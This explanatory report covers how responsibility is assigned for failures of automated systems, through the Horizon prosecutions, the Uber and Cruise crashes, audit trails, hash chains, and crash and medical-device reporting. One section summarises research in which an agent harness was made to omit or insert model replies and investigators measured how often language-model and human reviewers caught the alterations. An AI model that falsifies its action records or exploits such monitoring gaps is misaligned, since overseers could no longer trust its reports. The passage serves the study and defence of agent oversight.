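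In the earlier case where the firm needs two complaints, suppose a clinic manager is sure that the fault is real and will kill someone unless the firm acts. She thinks it equally likely that one other clinic will complain or that none will. Her silence would have a degree of responsibility of 1 if another clinic complains and 1/2 if none does, so her blame is (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 0.75. If she thought the fault had only a one in ten chance of being real, her blame would fall to 0.075.

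That would reward people for not finding out, so Chockler and Halpern allow the calculation to use either what someone believed or what they ought to have known, though the formula does not determine which standard to apply. They describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor has no blame for the patient's death if he is judged by what he believed. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that he should have checked the patient's blood pressure, in which case his blame is high.

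The formula does not include duty either. If a visitor in the waiting room overheard the call about chest pain and could have intervened, she might have the same degree of responsibility for staying silent as a receptionist whose job was to check bookings. Distinguishing between them requires something like the role-based responsibilities that Porter and colleagues describe. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, both of which matter to moral judgement. Their basic measure also doesn't account for the size of a contribution, although they suggest adding weights for that.

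Courts don't use these numbers to divide damages either. Chockler and Halpern note that under a standard American rule, a victim can recover the full amount from one wrongdoer if the other has no money. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern later reviewed a version that takes account of what is normal, since that affects what people call a cause. Any version requires working out what would have happened if a party had acted differently. That takes records of what each party did and, when AI agents act on one another's output, a way to find the step that went wrong.

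### The Horizon prosecutions

In the British Post Office scandal, people reported a fault and were then accused of causing it. Branches began using Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied, in 1999. Self-employed managers called subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office demanded that they make up the shortfalls the system showed. Many rang the helpline to say that the figures were wrong. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, followed the helpline's instructions about a shortfall of roughly £2,000 and watched it double. The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, prosecuted about 700 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases that relied on Horizon.

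Subpostmasters often believed they were the only ones with a problem, much as hospitals with a Therac-25 had. That began to change in 2009, when the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a civil case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

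Some of the people involved knew about faults while the prosecutions continued. In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that affected about 40 branches. In their notes, they considered changing the figures in branch accounts and warned of the effect on court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. That October a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey who had blamed Horizon for her shortfall, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The prosecution had not told her lawyers about the bug. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including hers and Jo Hamilton's. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose problems with it.

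Matthias's argument does not explain this, because Horizon was conventional software whose faults engineers could find and correct. The problem of many hands did contribute, since the subpostmaster saw the shortfall, Fujitsu's engineers saw the code and the Post Office's lawyers ran the case. But Nissenbaum expected people to blame the computer, and the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. Cooper and colleagues describe accountability as an obligation to explain oneself to a forum, such as a court, that can ask questions and impose penalties. Here the courts demanded explanations from the subpostmasters, who had the least information.

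If disclosure by either Fujitsu's engineers or the Post Office's lawyers would have stopped a particular prosecution, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each group's silence a degree of responsibility of 1, and neither could excuse itself by pointing to the other. Their blame would depend on what they knew or should have known about the bug at the time. The measure doesn't account for the lawyers' additional duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence.

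### The Uber crash and the moral crumple zone

On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

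The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The system identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car sounded its warning 0.2 seconds before impact. Investigators concluded that Vasquez had been looking at her phone. She glanced up about a second before impact and braked only after the car had hit Herzberg.

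Uber had also disabled the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations for the investigators, that system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 runs. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Its managers could review video of the drivers but rarely did.

Uber's managers had also received a warning. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the company's testing operations, emailed executives and lawyers about the programme's safety. According to The Information's *The Uber Whistleblower's Email* (2018), he wrote that cars were being damaged almost every other day and that some drivers did not seem properly trained. He recommended putting two people back in each car. Miller had written to people who could act on the problem, but the company did not make the change before Herzberg's death.

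The Safety Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

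Before those charges, Elish (2019) used the case in *Moral Crumple Zones* to develop an idea close to the liability sink. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver could be charged.

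Elish cites decades of research showing that pilots pay less attention as automation increases, and that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. This makes it reasonable to ask whether anyone could do the safety driver's job well. Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, shows how rules can assign the fault to the human. Under the certification standards she describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned.

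She does not think this happens after every accident. The Therac-25's operators largely escaped blame, in her view partly because months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer before the public heard about the overdoses.

Vasquez is a harder case for Elish's idea, because she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, that gives her a degree of responsibility of 1. If Volvo's braking system would also have prevented the death, Uber's decision to switch it off also has a degree of 1, and her responsibility does not reduce the company's. As for blame, Uber's engineers knew about the one-second delay, and its executives had Miller's email.

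Horizon fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, although Elish expects one to form soon after a highly publicised accident and the Post Office prosecuted people for years with little public attention. The mechanism was similar. As long as the Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable, a shortfall had to be the subpostmaster's fault, and calling the helpline did not change that.

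## Records that tie each step to a person or firm, 2017 to 2026

A shortfall in a Horizon branch account could come from a subpostmaster's mistake, a bug or a transaction that a Fujitsu employee had inserted, and the subpostmaster had no record showing which it was. Researchers have proposed several kinds of record that would link each step of an automated decision to whoever was responsible for it.

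The computer scientist Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) derives requirements for software from AI principles and policy documents around the world. These require that people can establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, and how its mechanical operation connects to the human decisions behind it. An ordinary log covers only part of this. The booking assistant's log might accurately show a two-minute call and a completed booking, but not who wrote the prompt or why the clinic let the assistant book unsupervised.

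A record can be complete without anyone having to answer for what is in it. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, argues that transparency is useful only insofar as it serves accountability, and that accountability requires relationships in which someone has to answer to the people affected. Post Office and Fujitsu staff made notes about the Horizon bug in 2010, but the notes did not help Seema Misra because nobody told her lawyers about the bug.

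*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a record that links technical events, such as training, testing and release, with human decisions, such as approvals and waivers, so that an organisation can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. If a manager at the software firm had approved a new prompt despite a failed test, the record of that approval could be more useful than the log of the call.

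### A flight recorder for robots

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots should carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record the robot's sensor data and internal state, so that investigators could discover how and why the robot caused an accident. Such a recorder might have shown which part of the Therac-25 failed at Hamilton.

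*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for a device or software module that records a robot's sensor readings, movements and control decisions. It is meant for near misses as well as accidents. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the researchers had built and tested versions for two small robots, the e-puck and MIRO.

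The design suits a machine that senses, decides and acts in one body. The booking assistant's parts run on several companies' computers, so there is no single place to put a recorder.

### Following data from one system to the next

Provenance is the history of a piece of data, including where it came from, who handled it and what they did to it. Scientists keep provenance records so that others can reproduce their work. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed using such records for accountability. The records would trace the data leading into a decision and the decision's effects, across every system and organisation involved. They would also cover design choices, such as which data to train a model on.

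If a fault causes disruption several systems away, the records could help an investigator determine whether a sensor gave bad readings, a designer chose poor data or someone applied a model to a task it did not suit. They could clear a firm or implicate it. Systems could also use the records while running, for example to reject data that had passed through an unreliable source. Singh and colleagues compare this record-keeping to tracking goods through a supply chain, but they present it as a research programme rather than a finished tool.

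Companies can combine their records more easily if they describe events in the same way. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, provides a vocabulary for this. An *entity* is a thing, such as a transcript. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities, as when software transcribes a call. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. The term is broader than "AI agent" and covers people, organisations and software.

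PROV also has a relation called "acted on behalf of", which links an agent to the party that delegated the work to it. That party retains some responsibility for the outcome. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a US government security standard with a similar aim, under which an action should be traceable to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". According to the same paper, organisations approximate traceability in practice with ticket numbers, build numbers and consistent identifiers. These can link a software change to a request for it, but can't show whether the change was justified.

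### The clinic call as a trace

A short trace of the call about chest pain might look like this. The details are invented.

| Step | Version | Input | Output | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the booking rules | Rules 3, approved by the manager | Clinic policy | "Send urgent callers to reception" | Clinic |
| 2. Transcribe the call | Transcriber 2.1 | The caller's voice | "I've had chest pain since this morning" | Software firm |
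| 3. Assemble the prompt | Prompt 17 | Rules and transcript | The full text sent to the model | Software firm |
| 4. Rate the urgency | Model release of 4 May | The text from step 3 | "Routine" | Model company |
| 5. Book a slot | Booking module 5.0 | "Routine" and the calendar | An appointment in a week | Software firm |
| 6. Check the bookings | Checklist 2 | The day's bookings | No change | Clinic |

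In PROV's terms, step 4 is an activity that used the assembled text and generated the rating "routine". The language model carried it out, acting on behalf of the model company. The assistant as a whole acted on behalf of the software firm, which acted on behalf of the clinic. The clinic therefore retains some responsibility, although it wrote none of the code.

If the text in step 3 were missing, it would be hard to tell who was at fault. Prompt 17 might have told the model to rate a caller as urgent only if he asked for an ambulance, which would be the software firm's mistake. Or the prompt might have passed on the clinic's rule correctly and the model still rated chest pain as routine, which would point to the model company. The other five rows would be identical in both cases. A missing entry for step 5 would matter much less, because the appointment would still be in the clinic's calendar.

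Even a full trace would not settle who was to blame. For example, it would show that the receptionist left the booking unchanged, but not whether she had time to check it.

### Hash chains and what they miss

The firm that keeps a log may want to change it after a complaint. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and in practice nobody can find two texts that produce the same string. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for checking AI agents' permissions, calculates each entry's hash from the previous hash, the entry's number and its contents:

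hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ eᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, eᵢ is the content of entry i, and ‖ means joining the pieces. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

Suppose the software firm logs all six steps and later changes the rating in entry 4 from "routine" to "urgent". The changed entry no longer matches h₄. If the firm recalculates h₄, the new value doesn't match h₅, which the firm calculated from the old one. To hide the change, the firm would have to recalculate every later hash too.

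The firm could do that if it controlled the whole log. It could also delete the last few entries, since the shorter chain would still be valid. The usual protection is to give the latest hash to someone else at regular intervals. If the clinic had kept a copy of h₆, it could tell that the firm had since altered or removed something.

None of this reveals an event that nobody logged. If the assistant handled 41 calls and logged 40, the chain would look the same as if there had been only 40 calls. The entry numbers would show no gap, because the system numbers only the entries it writes. The chain also cannot detect an entry that was false from the start. If the software firm recorded "urgent" when the model had answered "routine", the hash would show only whether the entry was changed later.

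### Why no firm holds the whole trace

The trace has been shown in one table, but the clinic would hold rows 1 and 6, the software firm rows 2, 3 and 5, and the model company row 4. The clinic may not know whom to ask for rows held beyond its accountability horizon. Cobbe and colleagues add that when a fault passes down the chain, a customer may notice odd behaviour but be unable to find out where the fault began.

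The chain can also differ from one use to the next. In one of their examples, a service that detects a face in a video may send it to a second service to identify the person, and the result may trigger a third to raise an alert. It may be clear which companies were involved only after the event. If the booking assistant used a translation service only for callers who didn't speak English, a map drawn from the chest pain call would omit that service. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have done relatively little to document these relationships between organisations.

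Even row 3 might not contain everything the model received. If the model company put its own hidden instructions in front of the software firm's text, those instructions could have caused the error. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes the more general problem that firms control different components and may be unable to predict how their changes will interact with other firms' components.

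AI agents can lengthen the chain while they work by starting other agents to handle parts of a task, and those may start more. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that such a chain can grow faster than anyone can trace it. The study also found that company boundaries give people opportunities to deflect blame, which one participant compared to Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure.

If the software firm sent a reference number with each request and the model company stored it, an investigator could match row 3 with row 4. Singh and colleagues suggest that companies could require this kind of visibility from one another by contract. That is more realistic for a hospital group than for one clinic because, as Cobbe and colleagues note, AI providers give smaller customers standard contracts.

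*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. A trace of the call mostly shows what each party contributed. Establishing what each party knew would require other records, including complaints. If three clinics had already complained about chest pain, the software firm's help desk files would be as relevant as its prompt.

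### Assigning duties before an accident

The last column of the clinic's table is different from the others, because a computer can log an input or a version number but cannot work out whose job a step was. People have to decide that beforehand. Ryan and colleagues developed a method for doing so in *What's my role?*

A team first lists the people, institutions and AI systems involved, then their tasks and duties and the things they use, such as a dataset or a warning. It draws these as a diagram, with arrows for who is responsible for what and who relies on whose work. The team then goes through the diagram with a list of prompts borrowed from safety engineering. It asks whether each task could be:

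- insufficient or only partly done
- assigned to the wrong party
- too much for whoever has it
- duplicated, or in conflict with another task
- missing
- early, late or out of order
- incorrect in some other way

For each problem, the team considers the effect on safety and adds or reassigns tasks. At the clinic's step 6, "too much" would prompt someone to ask whether a receptionist who is answering the phone can also check every booking. "Late" would prompt them to ask whether she checks the bookings soon enough to prevent harm to an urgent caller.

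Ryan and colleagues tried the method on two cases, starting with a retrospective analysis of the Uber crash in Tempe. Their diagram labels the car's collision warning "late" and Uber's risk analysis "insufficient", and shows how these failures left the safety driver with more to do and less time to do it. They could not trace Uber's part to individual employees because public documents did not identify them. The analysis also did not establish what Uber was liable for. Uber settled with the victim's family out of court, which Ryan and colleagues regard as a missed opportunity to test the law.

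The second case was a tool they were developing themselves to predict whether someone with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, within six months. They used the method before any accident had happened, and it showed that they needed to assign someone to check the software used to build the tool. They also assigned the developer to assess the training data, which unknown staff at many clinics had entered over years.

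For several other problems, the proposed remedy was for the doctor to discuss the prediction with the patient and rely on clinical judgement. Ryan and colleagues realised that this could lengthen consultations and overload the doctor, who might then take the blame for errors that began with the data or the software, but the exercise didn't remove that burden.

The evidence for the method is modest. The Uber analysis benefited from hindsight and a detailed accident report. Experts reviewed the diabetes model, but no accident has tested it, and Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that causing one for that purpose would be unethical. The method may be more immediately useful for forcing people to discuss who will do a job while they can still change the assignment.

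### Objections to keeping records

A trace of the chest pain call contains a patient's symptoms, so keeping every such trace forever would be a privacy risk. One way to reduce this risk is to separate the proof from the content. The system in *aiAuthZ* puts a hash of the content in the chain and stores the encrypted content separately. When the retention period ends, it erases the content and logs the erasure, and the chain can still be verified. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly keeps sensitive material private and publishes only hashes of it.

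This only partly answers the objection. Someone could guess a short phrase such as "chest pain", hash it and look for a match, unless the system mixes in a secret random value before hashing. Erasure also limits what an investigator can learn. If the clinic's patient complained after the software firm had erased the text in step 3, the investigator could use the chain to prove that the text had existed, but nobody could read it.

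Another objection is that keeping records takes extra work and computing resources. CSIRO's *Audit trail*, from Australia's national science agency, lists slower performance and extra development work as drawbacks. AECL refused an audit trail for the Therac-25, saying its computer had too little memory. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* offers free software that it says can add logging to existing systems with little effort. Firms can also limit detailed records to steps with serious consequences. But someone still has to store and read the records, and a small clinic may have nobody to do either.

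Companies may also refuse to share records because they contain trade secrets. Singh and colleagues reply that the law usually requires information about who was involved, what a system does with data and its risks, and less often how it works in detail. A model company could give the clinic a hash of its hidden prompt and show the prompt only to a court or regulator, which could use the hash to check that it was the original. This works if the court or regulator asks for the prompt. For years, the Horizon prosecutions relied on records whose keepers decided what to disclose.

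The most serious objection to logs is that whoever writes them can slant them. The software firm could leave out a step or describe it in a way that makes the model company look responsible. A second party can guard against this by keeping its own record. If the phone company billed for 41 calls and the assistant logged 40, comparing the two records would reveal the missing call. Researchers have tested this idea on AI agents.

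### Tracing what AI agents do

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before anything visibly goes wrong. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), about an agent that can read files and send messages, argues that a trace should include what the agent read, what it retrieved from memory, its intermediate decisions and the tools it used. If the agent sends a message to the wrong person, an investigator should be able to find the step where the mistake began.

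This trace is usually written by the harness, the program that passes messages between the language model and its tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept a log that only allowed additions, but the harness wrote it, and the other 13 kept no such log. A language model did the initial assessment, and another company's model agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks.

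Dai and colleagues then made the harness of aider, a coding agent, keep a false record. In 14 runs the harness left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. A hash chain over the record verified in all 28 runs.

Records can also be wrong by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts one tool request at a time. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects them and asks for a single request, but saves neither the model's original reply nor the rejection. Gaps from this or a similar cause appeared in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Across the whole study, the researchers judged only 33 of the 365 records they had not altered to be misleading, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

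Careful reading did not reliably reveal whether a record had been altered. The best of three language models correctly named the fault in 91% of runs when given the agents' records. But when Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each record, that model detected about half of the alterations. Another model detected 85% but also flagged 42% of the unaltered records. Human readers, deciding by majority, detected 37% of the alterations.

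Comparing the harness's record with a separate log of the traffic between harness and model worked much better. In a test whose rules the researchers had fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model provider's stored copies of the exchanges also matched the separate log exactly. In the clinic's case, an investigator could therefore use the model company's copies to find an omission by the software firm, if the model company had kept them and was willing to share them.

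*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example of how an auditor could use several records. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For emails with attachments, the firm's policy requires prior approval through a separate authorisation server, and each approval covers a particular recipient and file. A mail gateway independently logs what leaves the firm.

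The agent's log records that a user clicked to confirm one email, but the server has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the claim. The firm has lost the server's log for another email, so the auditor should record the question of approval as undecidable, not as a breach. The gateway also recorded four emails, but the agent's signed log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal path, its log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

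One reliable exception would disprove the claim, but an auditor could confirm it only with an independent record that would have captured every relevant email. Even then, the auditor could not know what the person who approved an email had understood.

Technical standards for these records are still being developed. Zhao and colleagues note that a September 2026 draft on identity for AI agents, from the body that writes internet standards, requires logs that reveal tampering. The minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

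*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) sets out levels of record-keeping for agents. At level 1, someone can recover the steps behind a decision in order, which most monitoring tools already allow. At level 2, someone can rerun the process with one step changed and the random choices in the other steps kept the same. An investigator could then change the clinic's prompt and see whether the model still rated chest pain as routine. The paper argues that finding the cause of a failure requires level 2, which no provision of the AI Act mandates.

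## Crash reports, device reports and public databases, 2018 to 2026

Logs help an investigator only if someone learns of the incident. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, says in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that before 2021 it had few prompt sources of information about crashes involving automated driving, and that these were inconsistent across manufacturers. On 29 June 2021 it ordered named companies to report such crashes. It has since amended the order three times, most recently in April 2025.

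### Which crashes companies must report

The Order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi. It also covers driver assistance systems, which steer and control the speed but require the driver to keep watching the road. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to the vehicle makers, suppliers and operators on an attached list, which includes the parts maker Bosch and the chip designer Nvidia. Robbie Miller, who warned Uber's executives before the Tempe crash, is listed as chief executive of Pronto AI.

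A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver just before impact. The reporting deadline depends on the technology and the damage.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance system |
|---|---|---|
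| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag opens, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle | 5 days | No report for this alone |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | 15th of the following month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month | No report |

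The deadline runs from when the company has notice of the crash. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. The company has to file what it knows and send an update if it receives materially new information, but it does not have to look for it. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

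The 2025 amendment loosened the reporting rules. The original Order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and required every company involved in a crash to report it. Now one report is generally enough unless another company has materially different information. This reduces duplicate paperwork, but NHTSA will less often have a second account to compare with the first. The current duty lasts until April 2028.

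### What the crash data can show

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but nobody can calculate a crash rate from them, because companies don't have to say how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. The counts also depend on how much a manufacturer learns about its vehicles' crashes, so a company with better monitoring can look more dangerous. Some cars send crash data to their maker almost at once. Others record little, and the maker may never hear about a crash unless the owner reports it and mentions that driver assistance was on.

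A crash report does not mean that the automated car was at fault. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report that Waymo filed about a July 2026 collision in Las Vegas. The robotaxi was slowing for a stop sign when an SUV hit it from behind. The SUV then struck a utility pole, rolled backwards and hit the robotaxi again. Waymo had to report the crash because the people in the SUV went to hospital.

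Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the software contributed to a crash, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. An engineer at another company would probably want to read these parts most.

Even so, the reports can reveal patterns that no single crash would show, and they go to a regulator that can act on them. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a self-driving car company, after 16 reported crashes in Dallas and Austin, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow or stationary ones and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. Only one crash caused an injury,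 which was minor. In August, about three and a half months after the investigation opened, Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update software that could change lanes without yielding.

The Order does not require a report when a car behaves dangerously without crashing. In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis, alleging that they break the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence was three links to video footage. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records no crashes or injuries, and the agency opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, the regulator learned of this flaw from a member of the public before anyone was hurt.

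### The part of the accident Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran over her and stopped but, according to Local News Matters (2024), did not detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

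Cruise did not mention the dragging in either the verbal summary of the crash it gave NHTSA or the written report the Order required. The version of the Order then in force also required an update after ten days, which gave the company another opportunity to include it.

The reports described a collision that a human driver had started, and omitted what Cruise's software did next. The robotaxi had a dangerous flaw that let it start moving again after hitting someone without locating that person, but a reader of the reports could reasonably have concluded that there was nothing to fix. Cruise reported on time and to the right recipient, but left out the information the recipient needed to act.

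California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The department said Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging at their first meeting, which Cruise disputed. The US Justice Department's inquiry became public in January 2024. Liedtke (2024) reported that the collision had by then derailed General Motors' self-driving ambitions.

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. In November, the company admitted giving the agency a false record, intending to influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charge as long as the company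 meets conditions such as cooperating with further investigations and sending prosecutors annual reports. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that officials gave Cruise credit for its internal investigation.

The fines came to $2 million, which is not much for a company the size of General Motors. Losing the permits probably hurt the company more. But both penalties depended on someone discovering the omission, and this crash injured a woman, was recorded on video and led to a police investigation. A misleading report about a minor crash on an empty road would be much harder to catch.

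### Reports about AI medical devices

The FDA's database MAUDE holds the problem reports that American law requires from device makers and hospitals. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%: a bioMérieux machine that identifies microorganisms and a blood glucose monitor from DarioHealth. (The paper's text says that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98%, but in its table the four largest product categories account for 82%.) Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that the two products are worse than others, since their manufacturers may report more conscientiously.

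None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 30% omitted the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 22% lacked a date and 13% the occupation. The location is particularly important for AI, because a tool that works well at one hospital may do badly at another with different patients. Manufacturers sometimes tried to find out more and failed. DarioHealth wrote in one report that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

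The categories can be misleading too. Both reports that DarioHealth filed as deaths stated or suggested that the device was not involved. Another company reported an injury after a heart analysis wrongly came back negative, but the company investigated and attributed the error to a human analyst. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, which would put it near the bottom of a ranking by number of reports. Both were classed as malfunctions, but they described failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

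It is also hard to tell whether the AI caused the problem. A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The rest may concern a battery, a broken cable, or an AI error that the reporter could not recognise.

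One device in the investigation was TruDi, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. TruDi had been on the market for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021, and in that time the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least 10 people were reportedly injured. Two patients who had strokes are suing. The device's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. That is a fair description of what such reports can establish, but the increase is a good reason to investigate. To determine whether the AI made TruDi less safe, investigators would need the number of operations before and after the change, and a record of what the screen showed the surgeon.

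Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an earlier analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm and only 4% a near miss. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that such reports seldom separate the AI from the hardware, the flow of data or the people using the device.

### Whether device reports lead to repairs

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled, typically about 15 months after authorisation. They searched for each device by name in MAUDE and in safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries, so they may have missed some entries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 14 had a report in MAUDE and 22 appeared in neither source. In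 many of those 22 cases, the manufacturer probably learned of the fault some other way, such as from its own tests or a customer's phone call, so reports may not be the main way of discovering faults.

Incomplete reports have persisted partly because the FDA has allowed them. For years it let manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports, and it said in 2019 that it had ended the practice. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, describes a BMJ study of all kinds of device that found such summaries continuing under exemptions the agency had not made public. In 57% of the summary reports, the manufacturer identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% were filed as one event but described several, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

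The FDA also has fewer people to read reports about AI. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The health department replied that the agency still applies the same standards and is recruiting.

Even better reports would miss some faults, because these don't show up in any individual case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. A healthy patient who was told 80% has no grounds for complaint, since one in five such patients should turn out to be healthy. Only someone who compares all 100 predictions with the results can find the error. Babic and colleagues therefore propose that manufacturers also send the FDA quarterly updates on changes to their training data, the conditions of use and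 the device's performance.

In November 2026 the head of ECRI, an American non-profit that works on patient safety, said the FDA had given it a contract to help develop a way of tracking AI devices across hospitals over time. He gave no timetable and was still looking for hospitals to take part. He also urged hospitals to decide, before buying a device, who has the authority to switch it off. ECRI has also opened its existing network for reporting device problems to AI and has received its first reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

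### Databases built from the news

Most AI products are neither vehicles nor medical devices, and much of what the public knows about their failures comes from journalists. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and submissions are usually links to news stories. Its editors group stories about the same event into a numbered incident and record the alleged developer, the operator and the people harmed. The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find and classify news articles, which lets it cover far more articles.

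Both depend on a journalist noticing the event. A lawsuit or a celebrity deepfake is much more likely to make the news than a patient with chest pain who received the wrong appointment. Medical device reports give a rough idea of how much may be missing. The FDA received at least 1,401 reports about AI devices in under five years, from one industry in one country. The totals aren't strictly comparable, because a report and an incident are different units, but very few of those reports can have had their own news story.

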